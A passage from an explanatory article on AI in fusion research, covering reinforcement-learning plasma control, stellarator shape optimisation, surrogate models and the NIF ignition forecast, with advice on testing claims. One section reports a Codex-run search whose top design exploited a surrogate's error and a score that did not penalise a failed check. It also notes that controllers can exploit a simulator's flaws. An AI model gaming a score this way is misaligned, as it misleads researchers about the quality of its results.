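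The speed of the cycle depends on the task. A plasma that starts to slide up or down can hit the wall within milliseconds, but its temperature profile (how the temperature falls from centre to edge) takes a hundred milliseconds or more to change.

Engineers traditionally calculate the coil currents before a shot and add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. This works well, but a new plasma shape can require a lot of redesign. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that work with trial and error. A neural network tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each result, and training gradually adjusts the network to increase its reward. Running an untrained network on a real tokamak would be too risky, so it trains on a simulator, which can be built from physics equations or trained on records of past shots.

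### Plasma shapes on TCV

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) described the first well-known success. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, used a physics simulator to train a network to run the magnets of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network used about 90 magnetic measurements to set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

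The team defined the goal as a score that rose as the plasma approached the desired shape, position and current. The network then trained on up to 5,000 copies of the simulator at once, usually for one to three days. Nobody knows a plasma's exact electrical resistance or pressure in advance, so the team varied both from run to run to train the network across the whole range. They also ended a run with a penalty if the plasma entered conditions that the simulator was known to model badly.

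The trained network controlled the real machine without further adjustment. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the network at a set time. In the first test, the network kept the current within about 0.5 per cent of its target on average and the plasma's edge within 0.75 centimetres, against a goal of 2 centimetres. Further tests produced tall, narrow plasmas, plasmas with a reversed D-shaped cross-section, and "snowflakes", which spread the escaping particles over several places on the wall. In the most unusual test, the network held two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

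Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have stabilised the droplets too, but only with extensive engineering. The main gain was therefore being able to request a new shape by changing the score and retraining. Other groups have since taken up the approach. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on magnetic control for DIII-D and the Chinese tokamaks EAST and HL-3, among others.

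### Avoiding an instability on DIII-D

A plasma with the right shape can still become unstable. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect into islands on a surface where the rotational transform is a fraction. If these islands grow, they can stop the plasma's rotation and cause a disruption, the sudden loss of the plasma. Tearing instabilities are the leading cause of disruptions, and simulations of them are far too slow to guide a machine in real time.

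Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, therefore trained one network on past DIII-D shots to predict the plasma 25 milliseconds ahead. It estimates the pressure and the "tearability", a number between 0 and 1 for how likely tearing is. This predictor then served as the simulator in which a second network learned to control the plasma. The reward was

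R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β is the plasma pressure on a standard scale, T is the tearability, and k is a threshold that people choose. Suppose k is 0.5. An action that leads to a pressure of 2.0 and a tearability of 0.4 earns 2.0. A bolder action that leads to 2.3 and 0.6 earns −0.1. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure only as far as the threshold allows.

The controller could change only the total power of the beams that heat the plasma and how strongly the top of the plasma's cross-section tapers towards a D shape. The team held other settings fixed to imitate the standard operating conditions planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. Tearing is a particular danger under those conditions.

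In a comparison shot with conventional control, tearing began at 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted half a second later. When the team ran the predictor on the recorded data, it gave a warning about 200 milliseconds before the tearing. The AI-controlled shots with k = 0.5 and k = 0.7 lasted to the planned end of their main phase. The most cautious setting, k = 0.2, failed. The controller cut the beam power early, and when a large instability approached, the power was already at its permitted minimum, a limit the training had not included. A fourth shot disrupted after the machine lost control of the plasma current, for reasons unrelated to the AI.

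The four AI-controlled shots described, two of which failed, are too few to give a reliable success rate. The comparison with earlier shots in the session, all but one of which disrupted, is encouraging, but the shots differed in more than the controller. Still, the experiment showed that a network trained only on a learned predictor could steer a real plasma.

### PACMAN

Most learned controllers began as one-off demonstrations, each with its own software. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a common framework called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning). In each cycle, it collects and checks sensor data, runs the models, passes their outputs to controllers, and checks the resulting commands before sending them on.

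The team aimed for a cycle of 5 to 50 milliseconds, though one of the five experiments they describe used 2 milliseconds. That is fast enough for most of the instabilities they study, but too slow for a plasma sliding into the wall.

| Task | What the model does | What changes in response | Model's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and heat-retaining layers | Chooses the heating directly, after reinforcement learning | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
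| Tearing | Estimates the probability of tearing | Aim of the microwave beams | 0.6 ms |
| Bursts from the plasma's edge | Estimates the probability of a burst | Nothing directly; a separate controller receives the warning | 0.2 ms |
| Waves linked to fast particles | Detects the waves and their type | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Profiles of rotation and density | Compresses each profile into a few numbers for an optimiser | Beam power and torque, microwaves, gas | 15 ms |

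In the tearing experiment, several microwave sources normally drive current away from the plasma's centre. When the predicted probability of tearing passes 10 per cent, the first source turns towards the surface where the instability would form. At 20 per cent the second follows, and so on. The mirrors that aim the microwaves take around 100 milliseconds to have an effect, so a prediction is useful only if it comes early enough. Seo and colleagues found about 200 milliseconds of warning in their analysis of the tearing shot, while the model for edge bursts typically gives about 100.

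The profile controller plans ahead using a network that converts measurements at 33 points from the centre to the edge into about ten numbers that change almost linearly. A conventional optimiser then calculates which combination of heating, torque and gas should bring these numbers closest to the target.

People still make most of the choices. They set the target pressure and profiles, how far ahead a predictor looks, the probability at which a controller reacts, and how strongly it responds. They can also choose which controllers run during each part of a shot. In the wave experiment, a user chooses which of two types of wave to control. The response is proportional to the gap between the measured level and the target.

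If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither and tells the operators. It also withholds commands when an essential sensor fails. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a poor action, and suggest adding an automatic safe shutdown. They call the five experiments successful, but present them mainly to illustrate the software and give no success rates.

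### From past shots to new machines

A controller trained on records of past shots learns from measurements that physicists cleaned up afterwards, but in live use it has only the rougher estimates available at the time. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, trained a model of the plasma on about 16,000 DIII-D shots. They used about 5,000 shots with both kinds of data to learn how live readings differ from clean ones, then trained the controller on simulated live readings. The controller also received a summary of the plasma's recent history, because two plasmas can look alike at one moment and then behave differently. The method followed its targets much better in simulation, but the tests on DIII-D itself showed only that it could work under difficult conditions.

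Learned models can also help to end a shot safely. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) applied them to the ramp-down, the final phase, when operators reduce the plasma current.

All these models serve one task or a few. A foundation model is trained once on a large, varied collection of data, and users then adapt it to many tasks. IBM Research's *Next-generation algorithms could move fusion from the lab to the grid* describes TokaMind, a foundation model that IBM built with the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the STFC Hartree Centre. The researchers trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 40 kinds of signal recorded on the British tokamak MAST between 1999 and 2013. On nearly all of 14 test tasks, it beat models trained for that task alone, most clearly in long-range forecasts. It has only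 9 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a language model has. So far it covers only one machine, and Rob Akers of the Atomic Energy Authority says there is "still a lot of heavy lifting" before anyone can use such a model in an experiment.

Designers of a machine that has never run have no past shots to learn from, so they depend on physics simulators. Google DeepMind's TORAX (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024) calculates how heat, particles and electric current move through a tokamak plasma. Temperature and density are nearly constant on each flux surface, so the program only has to simulate how they change from the centre to the edge. It can also use learned models in place of slow physics calculations.

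TORAX is differentiable, which means it can calculate how its result would change if each input changed slightly. An optimiser can use this to work out which way to adjust every setting, without running a separate simulation for each one. TORAX's results agree with those of RAPTOR, an established simulator. *TokaGrad* (2026), which introduces a similar simulator, compares it with TORAX only for plasmas with ordinary confinement. TORAX had no equivalent to the new simulator's treatment of the jump to the better-confined state that many tokamaks use.

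Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a US company, is working with DeepMind to plan how to run SPARC, a tokamak it is building in Massachusetts to show a net gain of fusion energy. The company's announcement, *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level*, describes how AI can use TORAX to search for combinations of fuelling, radio-wave heating and magnet currents that give high performance within the machine's limits. The company also hopes to use AI to control the plasma in real time, for example by shifting its shape to keep escaping heat from overloading one part of the wall. These are plans, and the announcement reports no measured improvement. Google has also invested in the company and agreed to buy power from its first commercial plant.

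### How a stellarator design takes shape

A tokamak's operators can correct many problems during a shot. In a stellarator, much depends on the shape of the field, which designers must settle before they build the coils. They usually start with the plasma's outer surface and describe it by numbers. A plain ring needs only two, the radius R₀ of the ring and the radius a of the tube:

R = R₀ + a cos θ and Z = a sin θ.

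R and Z are again the distance from the vertical axis and the height, and θ is the angle the short way round the tube. To get a stellarator, designers add waves that depend on both θ and the position along the ring. Each wave has a coefficient that sets its size. *ConStellaration* (Cadena, Merlo and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the German company Proxima Fusion, uses 80 such coefficients per shape.

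A program such as VMEC or DESC then computes the equilibrium inside that surface. Other programs calculate the rotational transform, how well the field holds bouncing particles, whether the plasma is likely to be stable, and how compact the machine would be. An optimiser changes the coefficients and repeats the process, often thousands of times. Once the field is good enough, a second stage looks for coils that can produce it. If the coils would be too twisted or too close to the plasma, the designers have to change the surface. The coils of Wendelstein 7-X had to be accurate to within millimetres.

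In this process, a learned model can propose shapes or replace a slow simulation, and a language model can run the search. AI may also help with more routine work. The design paper *Single-Shot Single-Stage Stellarators* (2026) states that its authors used Claude to polish their code and to draft and revise the text.

### Proposing shapes

The ConStellaration dataset contains about 158,000 surfaces for quasi-isodynamic stellarators, whose magnetic fields are designed so that the outward drifts of a bouncing particle cancel on average and the plasma carries almost no net current. The dataset comes with three challenge problems: achieving a simple geometric property, finding a field that simple coils can produce, and finding the best trade-offs between compactness and simple coils in a stable plasma.

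Cadena and colleagues tried three conventional optimisers on the first two problems. Only one produced designs that met all the requirements, taking 18 hours for the first problem and 34 hours for the second on 96 virtual processors. They also relaxed the requirements and trained a model on the dataset, in which only 41 shapes met the relaxed requirements for the first problem and 52 for the second. The model proposed new shapes, and the simulator confirmed that some were valid.

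Valid stellarator shapes are hard to find, even between two good designs. If the valid designs formed a region shaped like the letter C, a straight line between its tips would run through the empty middle, so the average of two good designs can be a bad one. In *CHORD*, Cadena and Merlo (2026) trained a network to compress each shape into a short code and turn codes back into shapes, penalising it whenever a shape halfway between two valid designs broke a requirement. When they interpolated between two very different families of stellarator, up to 81 per cent of the shapes in the middle were valid, compared with 50 per cent for a similar network without the penalty and 28 per cent for averaging the original coefficients.

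They then used the method to fill gaps between the designs that five conventional searches had found for the compactness problem. After a quick screening, 93 per cent of about 1,200 new designs passed the detailed simulation. The largest gap in aspect ratio (the radius of the ring divided by that of the tube) fell from 1.25 to 0.51. This gave designers more options, but the overall measure of trade-off quality improved only modestly.

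Cadena and Merlo also ran a standard optimiser on the network's codes and on the original coefficients, with the same budget for each. It found valid designs only when it searched the codes. This is close to a direct comparison with a conventional method, though they point out that other methods might succeed with the original coefficients. The network also had an advantage from its training data, which had taken about 73,000 processor-hours to produce. A related project, *Data-Driven Generation of Compact Quasi-Isodynamic Stellarators* (2026), trains a generator on about 27,000 ConStellaration shapes and 409 others that were optimised more carefully.

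### Reducing turbulence

Experiments on Wendelstein 7-X have confirmed that an optimised magnetic field reduces the losses from drifting particles. According to *Low-dimensional geometry learning for turbulence prediction in optimized stellarators* (2026), turbulence now limits how well the plasma's core holds its heat. Simulating turbulence is slow, and an optimiser has to recalculate it after every change of shape.

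StellFoundry addresses this problem. According to Nuclear News' *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research* (2026), it is one of the projects that use STELLAR-AI, a computing platform led by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The StellFoundry team trained a surrogate model, which quickly approximates the full simulation, on more than 200,000 turbulence simulations. In *AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* by Churchill, Landreman and colleagues (2026), an optimisation with the surrogate took less than 10 minutes, about 72 times faster than with the full simulation.

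A further simulation of the first designs showed almost no gain in plasma temperature, even though the surrogate had predicted 25 to 50 per cent less heat loss through turbulence. Turbulence stays weak until the temperature falls steeply enough from centre to edge, then grows rapidly, so a plasma settles near that critical steepness, much as a sandpile settles near the slope at which grains start to slide. The optimiser had reduced turbulence at a steepness the plasma would never reach.

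Churchill and colleagues therefore changed the goal to raising the critical steepness itself, and the optimiser raised it by 35 to 70 per cent. Each optimisation step now needed 72 turbulence estimates, which would have been impractical without the surrogate. The researchers checked the final shape with the full turbulence simulation.

The researchers then asked the coding agent Codex to explore different settings for the optimiser. Codex wrote a search program that ran several hundred optimisations over about 72 hours, keeping the best settings in each round and varying them. The highest-scoring design was an error. At two places in the plasma, the surrogate predicted almost no turbulence however steeply the temperature fell. The surrogate averages 100 networks, and their predictions for those places varied widely, probably because the shape was unlike anything in the training data. The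 shape also failed a check for nested flux surfaces. The score did not penalise failing this check, so the search went on to favour similar shapes.

Among the designs that passed the checks, the predicted temperature of the nuclei at the plasma's centre rose by about 20 per cent in the median case and 44 per cent in the best. Earlier work that used the old goal and ran the full simulation inside the optimiser gained about 10 per cent. Both the goal and the method changed, so the difference doesn't measure what the AI alone contributed. The predictions hold the density and the electrons' temperature fixed and use a simplified treatment of the electrons. Churchill and colleagues warn against reading them as forecasts for a reactor.

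### A language model in charge of the search

Zhang, Meng and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization*, gave a language model a larger role in the search. After each round, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the results and chooses which earlier design to continue from, which boundary coefficients may change, and how much weight each goal gets. DESC then optimises the design, which is checked against fixed rules for acceptability. The model cannot alter the physics or those rules.

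Zhang and colleagues started from 23 designs, of which 5 met every requirement, and after eight rounds 19 did. Quasisymmetry helps to confine bouncing particles, and the typical departure from it fell by more than half. The sharpest bends in the surface became about half as sharp. The study did not compare the model with a human expert or a simple automatic rule given the same computing time, so the result shows that the model can run a useful search, but not that it searches better than existing methods.

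### New ideas or better settings?

There is a good argument that AI has only found better points in spaces that people defined. People chose the coils, measurements and score on TCV, and two actuators and a threshold on DIII-D. The stellarator searches use coefficients, simulations and requirements that people wrote down beforehand. The most important step in the turbulence work was noticing that the goal was wrong, and Churchill and colleagues do not credit an AI with it. The new goal was not original either, since Cadena and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that had already optimised a stellarator this way. The agent got stuck making small changes when Churchill's team told it to rely on its own reasoning instead of a fixed search program.

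The best evidence on the other side is behaviour that nobody requested. When Degrave and colleagues asked only for a steady position and current, their network made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. It also combined two sets of coils to drive the plasma current, although conventional controllers usually give each set a separate role. In the turbulence study, the optimiser barely changed the plasma's cross-sections but pushed them outwards, so that the magnetic axis twisted more through space. Designers could try this change on other machines. After a short request, Codex had written the search method and chosen the ranges of the settings, so people had not defined every part of the search space.

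Physicists already knew that rounder plasmas are easier to hold, so the network rediscovered a known solution. The shared use of coils is closer to a new engineering idea, because it departs from usual practice and engineers could adopt it without the network. The twisted axis could become a physical idea if someone showed that it reduces turbulence in general, but Churchill and colleagues do not test this. For now, most of these results are more accurately described as better settings than as new ideas.

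Physicists may yet learn something about tearing from prediction models. AIP's *Artificial intelligence brings us closer to realizing the promise of nuclear fusion* (2026) reports on a review by Cristina Rea and Stuart Benjamin. Benjamin says studies of large experimental datasets have given new insights into how tearing works, though the article doesn't name any. But Seo and colleagues call their predictor a black box that cannot explain what causes an instability.

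*EurekaBench* (2026) tests more directly whether AI agents can discover new scientific insights. In its fusion problems, an agent uses TORAX and other simulators to run its own experiments on a virtual tokamak. It can vary the plasma's shape, heating and boundary conditions, and must then interpret the results.

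## How can a claim about a fusion plasma or reactor be tested?

An agent that experiments on a virtual tokamak can at best find out how the simulator behaves. A real plasma may behave differently, and a power plant raises further questions. Physicists and engineers answer them with a series of tests, roughly in this order:

| Test | What passing establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with exact solutions | The program solves its equations correctly | Whether the equations describe a plasma |
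| Comparison with an independent program | The answer does not depend on one team's code | Errors that both programs share |
| Comparison with held-out experiments | The model fits real plasmas it was not built from | Plasmas under other conditions |
| Prediction fixed before the shot | Nobody adjusted the model to fit the result | Whether the prediction was lucky |
| Success on another machine | The result does not depend on one machine's quirks | Larger and hotter plasmas |
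| Net energy | Fusion releases more energy than a stated input | Whether the whole plant gains energy |
| Sustained operation | The plant delivers power reliably | Whether anyone can afford to build more |

### Testing the program

Code verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly. The simplest way is to compare its output with a known exact solution, such as the equilibria that disproved Grad's conjecture. Most plasma equations have no known exact solution in the cases that matter, so testers invent a solution and change the equation to fit it. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) applies this method to an open-source toolkit for plasma simulation.

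Suppose a program is meant to solve u″ = u², where u″ is the second derivative of u. A tester picks u = x⁴, which is not a solution because it makes the left side 12x² and the right side x⁸. Adding 12x² − x⁸ to the right side gives a new equation that x⁴ solves exactly. The tester runs the program on the new equation and compares the output with x⁴.

The tester then repeats the run on finer grids. A common formula estimates u″ from the values at three neighbouring points. For x⁴ at x = 1 the true value is 12, and the formula gives 12.02 with a spacing of 0.1 and 12.005 with a spacing of 0.05. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, as theory predicts for this formula. A mistyped coefficient would usually leave an error that stops shrinking. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) therefore requires the error to fall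 at the predicted rate. *Spectrally Accelerated Edge and Scrape-Off Layer Gyrokinetic Turbulence Simulations* (2024) applies the same test to a plasma turbulence program in three magnetic geometries, one of them a ring.

Testers can verify the simulator that produced a neural network's training data, but they have to measure the network's own errors case by case. The network has no grid spacing to refine, and theory rarely predicts how fast its error should fall as the training data grow.

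Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence if they share an assumption. VMEC and DESC both assume nested magnetic surfaces, so they could agree closely on a stellarator whose real field has islands. A program without that assumption would be a more informative check.

### Testing the model against experiments

Validation means checking whether the equations, and the program that solves them, match measurements. For a learned model, researchers train it on some experiments and compare its predictions with measurements from experiments left out of the training.

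The choice of which experiments to hold out for testing can decide how well a model scores. Tokamak teams often run several nearly identical shots in a row. If they divide the shots at random, the training data will contain near-copies of the test cases, and the model can do well by memorizing them. Holding out a whole experimental campaign, or every shot above a certain pressure, makes the test harder and closer to how people want to use the model.

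Even a well-chosen test set loses its value if researchers keep adjusting the model after seeing its score. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down a prediction before the experiment.

### The ignition forecast

The best-known prediction of this kind comes from the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which uses lasers instead of magnetic confinement. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a small capsule of deuterium and tritium so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. LLNL says a shot achieves ignition when fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered.

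On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) and fusion released 3.15 MJ, the first ignition in any laboratory. A few days earlier, a team at LLNL had given the laboratory's leaders a forecast for the experiment. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) explains how the team made it.

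The team started from a record shot in August 2021 and three attempts to repeat it, which had shown how sensitive the design was to small imperfections. They used eight numbers to describe what can go wrong in an implosion, including uneven X-rays, badly timed shocks, and capsule material mixing into the fuel. They ran about 30,000 simulations with different values of these numbers and trained a neural network to reproduce the results.

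They then worked backwards from each past shot to find the values that would explain the measured neutrons, temperature, size and shape of the fuel. This takes about a million evaluations, far too many for the simulator but easy for the network. From the four shots together, they estimated how much the imperfections vary from shot to shot.

The new design had a thicker capsule and more laser energy. The team might have only two weeks before a shot, too little time for another 30,000 simulations, so they ran a few dozen and adjusted the existing network to match the results. They then fed the estimated imperfections through the adjusted network to get a range of likely energy yields.

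Published figures for the chance of ignition differ. LLNL gives 50.2 per cent for the new design and 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design, while Kustowski and colleagues give 48 and 7 per cent. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), the full account in *Science*, puts the chance above 70 per cent and describes the prediction as made before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives that paper's figure as 74 per cent and reports, from an interview with co-author Kelli Humbird, that later changes to the model's physics raised it from 50 to 70. The forecast leaders saw before the shot was therefore about 50 per cent. The higher figure seems to come from a model the team improved afterwards, so it is weaker evidence that the model could predict the result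 in advance.

One success is weak evidence about whether either percentage was right. It favours a forecaster who said 74 per cent over one who said 50 by only about 1.5 to 1, and one who said 50 over one who said 17 by about 3 to 1. A failure would not have refuted a 50 per cent forecast either. The measured yield is more informative. It fell in the upper part of a range that the model gave a 50 per cent chance of containing the result, so the model also predicted the size of the yield roughly correctly.

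Humbird told LLNL that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The team then forecast later shots, which Kustowski and colleagues say "begin to form a validation set". With enough shots, anyone could check whether about 70 per cent of those given a 70 per cent chance of ignition do ignite. That would still test the model only on NIF, whose imperfections it was fitted to.

Later results show how misleading a single shot can be. An improved target design produced 5.0 MJ in February 2025 and 8.6 MJ when it was retested in April. LLNL (2026) attributes the increase to a better-made target and improved laser delivery. Someone comparing the February shot with an April shot of a different design could easily have wrongly attributed the difference to the design.

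### Energy gain and where to draw the boundary

The energy gain, Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy supplied. For a machine that runs continuously, physicists divide fusion power by the power that heats the plasma. Both ratios depend on which inputs are counted.

| NIF shot | Energy counted as input | Input (MJ) | Fusion output (MJ) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Absorbed by the capsule | 0.25 | 1.35 | About 5 |
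| August 2021 | Laser light | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | Laser light | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| December 2022 | Electricity for the laser | About 300 | 3.15 | About 0.01 |
| April 2025 | Laser light | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Whether a fusion shot gained energy depends on which energy input is counted. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* correctly reported that the 2021 shot produced about five times the energy that the capsule absorbed. But the shot produced less energy than the laser delivered, because most of the laser's energy never reaches the capsule. The 2022 shot produced more energy than the laser light carried, but only about a hundredth of the electricity that the laser drew from the grid.

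LLNL's latest annual report lists the April 2025 shot as the record. Yields rose and fell before that shot, according to a list from IFPiLM, a Polish plasma institute. After the first success, the shots that ignited produced 3.9, 2.4, 3.4, 5.2, 4.1, 5.0 and 8.6 MJ, with laser energies between 1.9 and 2.2 MJ.

A power plant also loses energy when it turns heat into electricity. Suppose a plant converts 40 per cent of its fusion energy into electricity and its laser turns 10 per cent of its electricity into light. Each megajoule of laser light then takes 10 MJ of electricity, which takes 25 MJ of fusion energy. The plant therefore needs a Q of 25 just to run its laser, and more to have electricity to sell. LLNL plans an upgrade to 2.6 MJ of laser light that could give yields above 30 MJ, a Q of about 12. NIF wasn't designed for efficiency because it exists mainly for nuclear weapons research,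 and a power plant would use a different laser.

A plant also has to keep running. Humbird told Gizmodo that NIF can make a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, whereas LLNL says a plant would have to achieve ignition many times a second. Wear is also a problem, and LLNL has lowered NIF's maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while it repairs the equipment that holds the final optics. Magnetic machines have a similar gap between plasma performance and plant performance, because the usual Q leaves out the electricity for magnets, cooling and pumps.

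### Models outside their training data

A learned model can be accurate on every test case and still be wrong about a new machine. If all the training data for a turbulence surrogate came from below the critical steepness, the surrogate could fit the data perfectly by predicting weak turbulence everywhere. Testing it on held-out cases from the same range would not reveal the error.

Accurate predictions do not prove that a network has captured the physics. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran a network designed to learn how a system responds to a push at a single point. In their test problem, a push at A affects B exactly as much as the same push at B affects A. The network's predictions had an error of about one part in ten million, but the response it had learned lacked this symmetry and violated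 the boundary condition.

Such errors matter most in new designs. LLNL's Multi-Agent Design Assistant, which includes a specially trained language model, ran thousands of simulations from a designer's capsule sketch and written request, and produced a novel target design. The more a design differs from past targets, the fewer shots there are to test whether its simulations can be trusted.

### Optimisers that exploit errors

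An optimiser makes this problem worse because it searches for the best score, and a design can score well either because it is good or because the surrogate's prediction for it is wrong. In the stellarator search by Churchill's team, the top design scored highest because of such an error.

Random errors in a surrogate model are enough to make a search appear to find a better design. Suppose 1,000 designs all lose the same amount of heat, and the surrogate predicts each loss with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 per cent. The design with the lowest prediction will typically appear to lose about 32 per cent less heat than it does. With a million designs, the figure is about 49 per cent. The apparent improvement grows with the number of designs searched.

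The remedy is to re-evaluate the winning design with a method that was not used to choose it. In the imagined case, a full simulation would show no improvement. Researchers can also train several networks and penalise designs for which their predictions differ, although networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction. Another option is to add full simulations of the leading designs to the training data and search again. An optimiser that runs the full simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors, so eventually someone has to measure a real plasma.

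### Weak comparisons

A claim that AI is faster or better also depends on the method it was compared with. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method for solving equations related to fluids, including those for plasmas. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 that the results were similar or mixed.

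The Princeton physicists McGreivy and Hakim checked whether the 76 papers that reported beating a standard method had followed two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Without this rule, a method could appear many times faster only because it used a coarser grid, which speeds up any solver. The second is to compare against a standard method that is efficient for the problem. They judged that 60 of the 76 papers (79 per cent) broke at least one rule, 2 possibly did, and 14 made a fair comparison. The only paper on magnetohydrodynamics reported a millionfold speed-up and broke the first rule.

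They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods. In seven, the standard method beat machine learning. One network that was 24 times faster in the original paper was 10 times slower than the stronger method. In another case machine learning still did better, but its advantage fell from a factor of 1,000 to 7.

To check whether papers leave out unfavourable results, McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on a type of network that specialists already knew to be slower than standard solvers for such problems. Only 5 mentioned the network's relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that reported outperforming a standard solver. This suggests that researchers omit unfavourable comparisons, although McGreivy and Hakim call it evidence rather than proof.

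Their search ended in April 2023 and covered only fluid-related equations. They excluded control problems and problems of inferring unknown quantities from data, so their 79 per cent figure doesn't apply to the tokamak controllers or the ignition forecast. The figure applies most directly to claims that a surrogate can replace a simulation.

Later work has mostly built on the finding. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) accepts it and recommends comparing methods at a fixed physical accuracy, measured by quantities that matter for the application. It also warns against comparing a network built for one equation and one geometry with general-purpose software. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) argues that learned solvers can become more accurate than the simulations they were trained on. If so, researchers should judge both against a more accurate reference, because when a network's results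 differ from those of its training simulator, the network may be closer to the truth.

Huang and colleagues also count the computing used to train a surrogate. If a surrogate is trained on 10,000 simulations, it has to replace more than 10,000 before it saves any computing. In their test on fluid seeping through a porous material, a popular type of network had to be queried more than 30,000 times to break even at errors below 1 per cent. In the paper that introduced this type of network, the speed-up was 440-fold per query but only about 1.5-fold for the whole task.

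The turbulence surrogate used by Churchill's team was trained on more than 200,000 simulations. If each took about as much computing as a simulation the surrogate replaces, the surrogate saves computing overall only after about 2,800 optimisation steps of 72 estimates each. A search with hundreds of optimisations could plausibly exceed that number, but someone checking a single design would do better to run the simulation.

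### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine that its users keep updating with measurements from that machine. NIF's forecasting model resembles one because its estimate of what goes wrong comes from NIF's own shots. LLNL hopes eventually to compare experiments with simulations in real time and let software choose the next shot within milliseconds.

Engineers can use a twin to test situations they would not want to try on the machine. They can simulate a failed sensor, a delayed command, or a plasma that starts close to a limit, and see whether the controller responds safely. If the machine's measurements begin to diverge from the twin's predictions, the difference may reveal a worn part or a faulty instrument before it causes damage.

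A digital twin cannot test physics that its equations leave out. A close match with the latest data is weak evidence that the twin is accurate, because its users have just adjusted it to fit those data. A fairer test is how well it predicts the next shot before its users update it with that shot's results. A controller's success in the twin it trained in is also weak evidence, since the controller may have learned to exploit the twin's errors. Testing the controller in a separately written simulator would help.

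If nobody has built the machine, there are no measurements to update the model with, so the model is an ordinary simulation, whatever its makers call it. Engineers can use it to compare designs but not to confirm that one works.

### A stellarator said to halve heat loss

Suppose a company announces that AI has designed a stellarator that loses half as much heat. The claim needs a precise meaning before it can be tested, because a steady plasma loses heat exactly as fast as the heating supplies it. The company might mean that the new design needs 5 megawatts (MW) of heating to hold 1 megajoule (MJ) of energy in the plasma, while a reference design needs 10 MW. The plasma in the new design would then take 0.2 seconds to lose as much heat as it holds, instead of 0.1.

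To be fair, the test should compare the AI-generated design with the best conventional design of the same size, field strength and plasma density, optimised with as much computing time. A stellarator from the 1990s would be a weak baseline.

If the 5 MW figure comes from a surrogate that ranked a million candidates, it may be largely error. The company should run full simulations of both designs with verified programs and show that finer grids give the same answer. Another group should then repeat the calculation with independent programs, including one that does not assume nested surfaces. If they find that the new design needs 6 MW, the claimed reduction falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but it is now a credible claim about the equations.

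Next, the programs have to predict heat loss in existing stellarators, using shots that were not used to adjust the programs. If their predictions are typically within 20 per cent of the measurements, the new design should need between 4.8 and 7.2 MW and the reference between 8 and 12 MW, so the improvement is larger than the error. If they are only within 40 per cent, the ranges overlap, at 3.6 to 8.4 MW and 6 to 14 MW. The advantage might still be real if both predictions are wrong in the same direction, but the company would have to show that they are.

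The next step is to build the machine. Before the first plasma, operators can trace the field lines with an electron beam to check that the coils produce the intended surfaces. Before the heating experiments, the company should publish its prediction and state what result would count as failure, such as needing more than 8 MW. One good shot is not enough, since NIF got two very different results from the same design. The operators should repeat the experiment on different days and, if the coils allow it, also run the machine with a field closer to the reference design. If heat loss then rises as predicted, the improvement probably came from the shape of the new field rather than from a cleaner wall or better heating.

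Testing the design on a second machine, preferably larger and built by another team, would show whether the advantage carries over. Even if it does, the design may be far from net energy. If the plasma produces 0.5 MW of fusion power, cutting the heating from 10 MW to 5 MW raises Q from 0.05 to 0.1. A power plant would need a much higher Q, enough electricity left over after running its own equipment, and parts that survive years of neutrons and heat.

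## How can one tell that a result is new, and whose idea it was?

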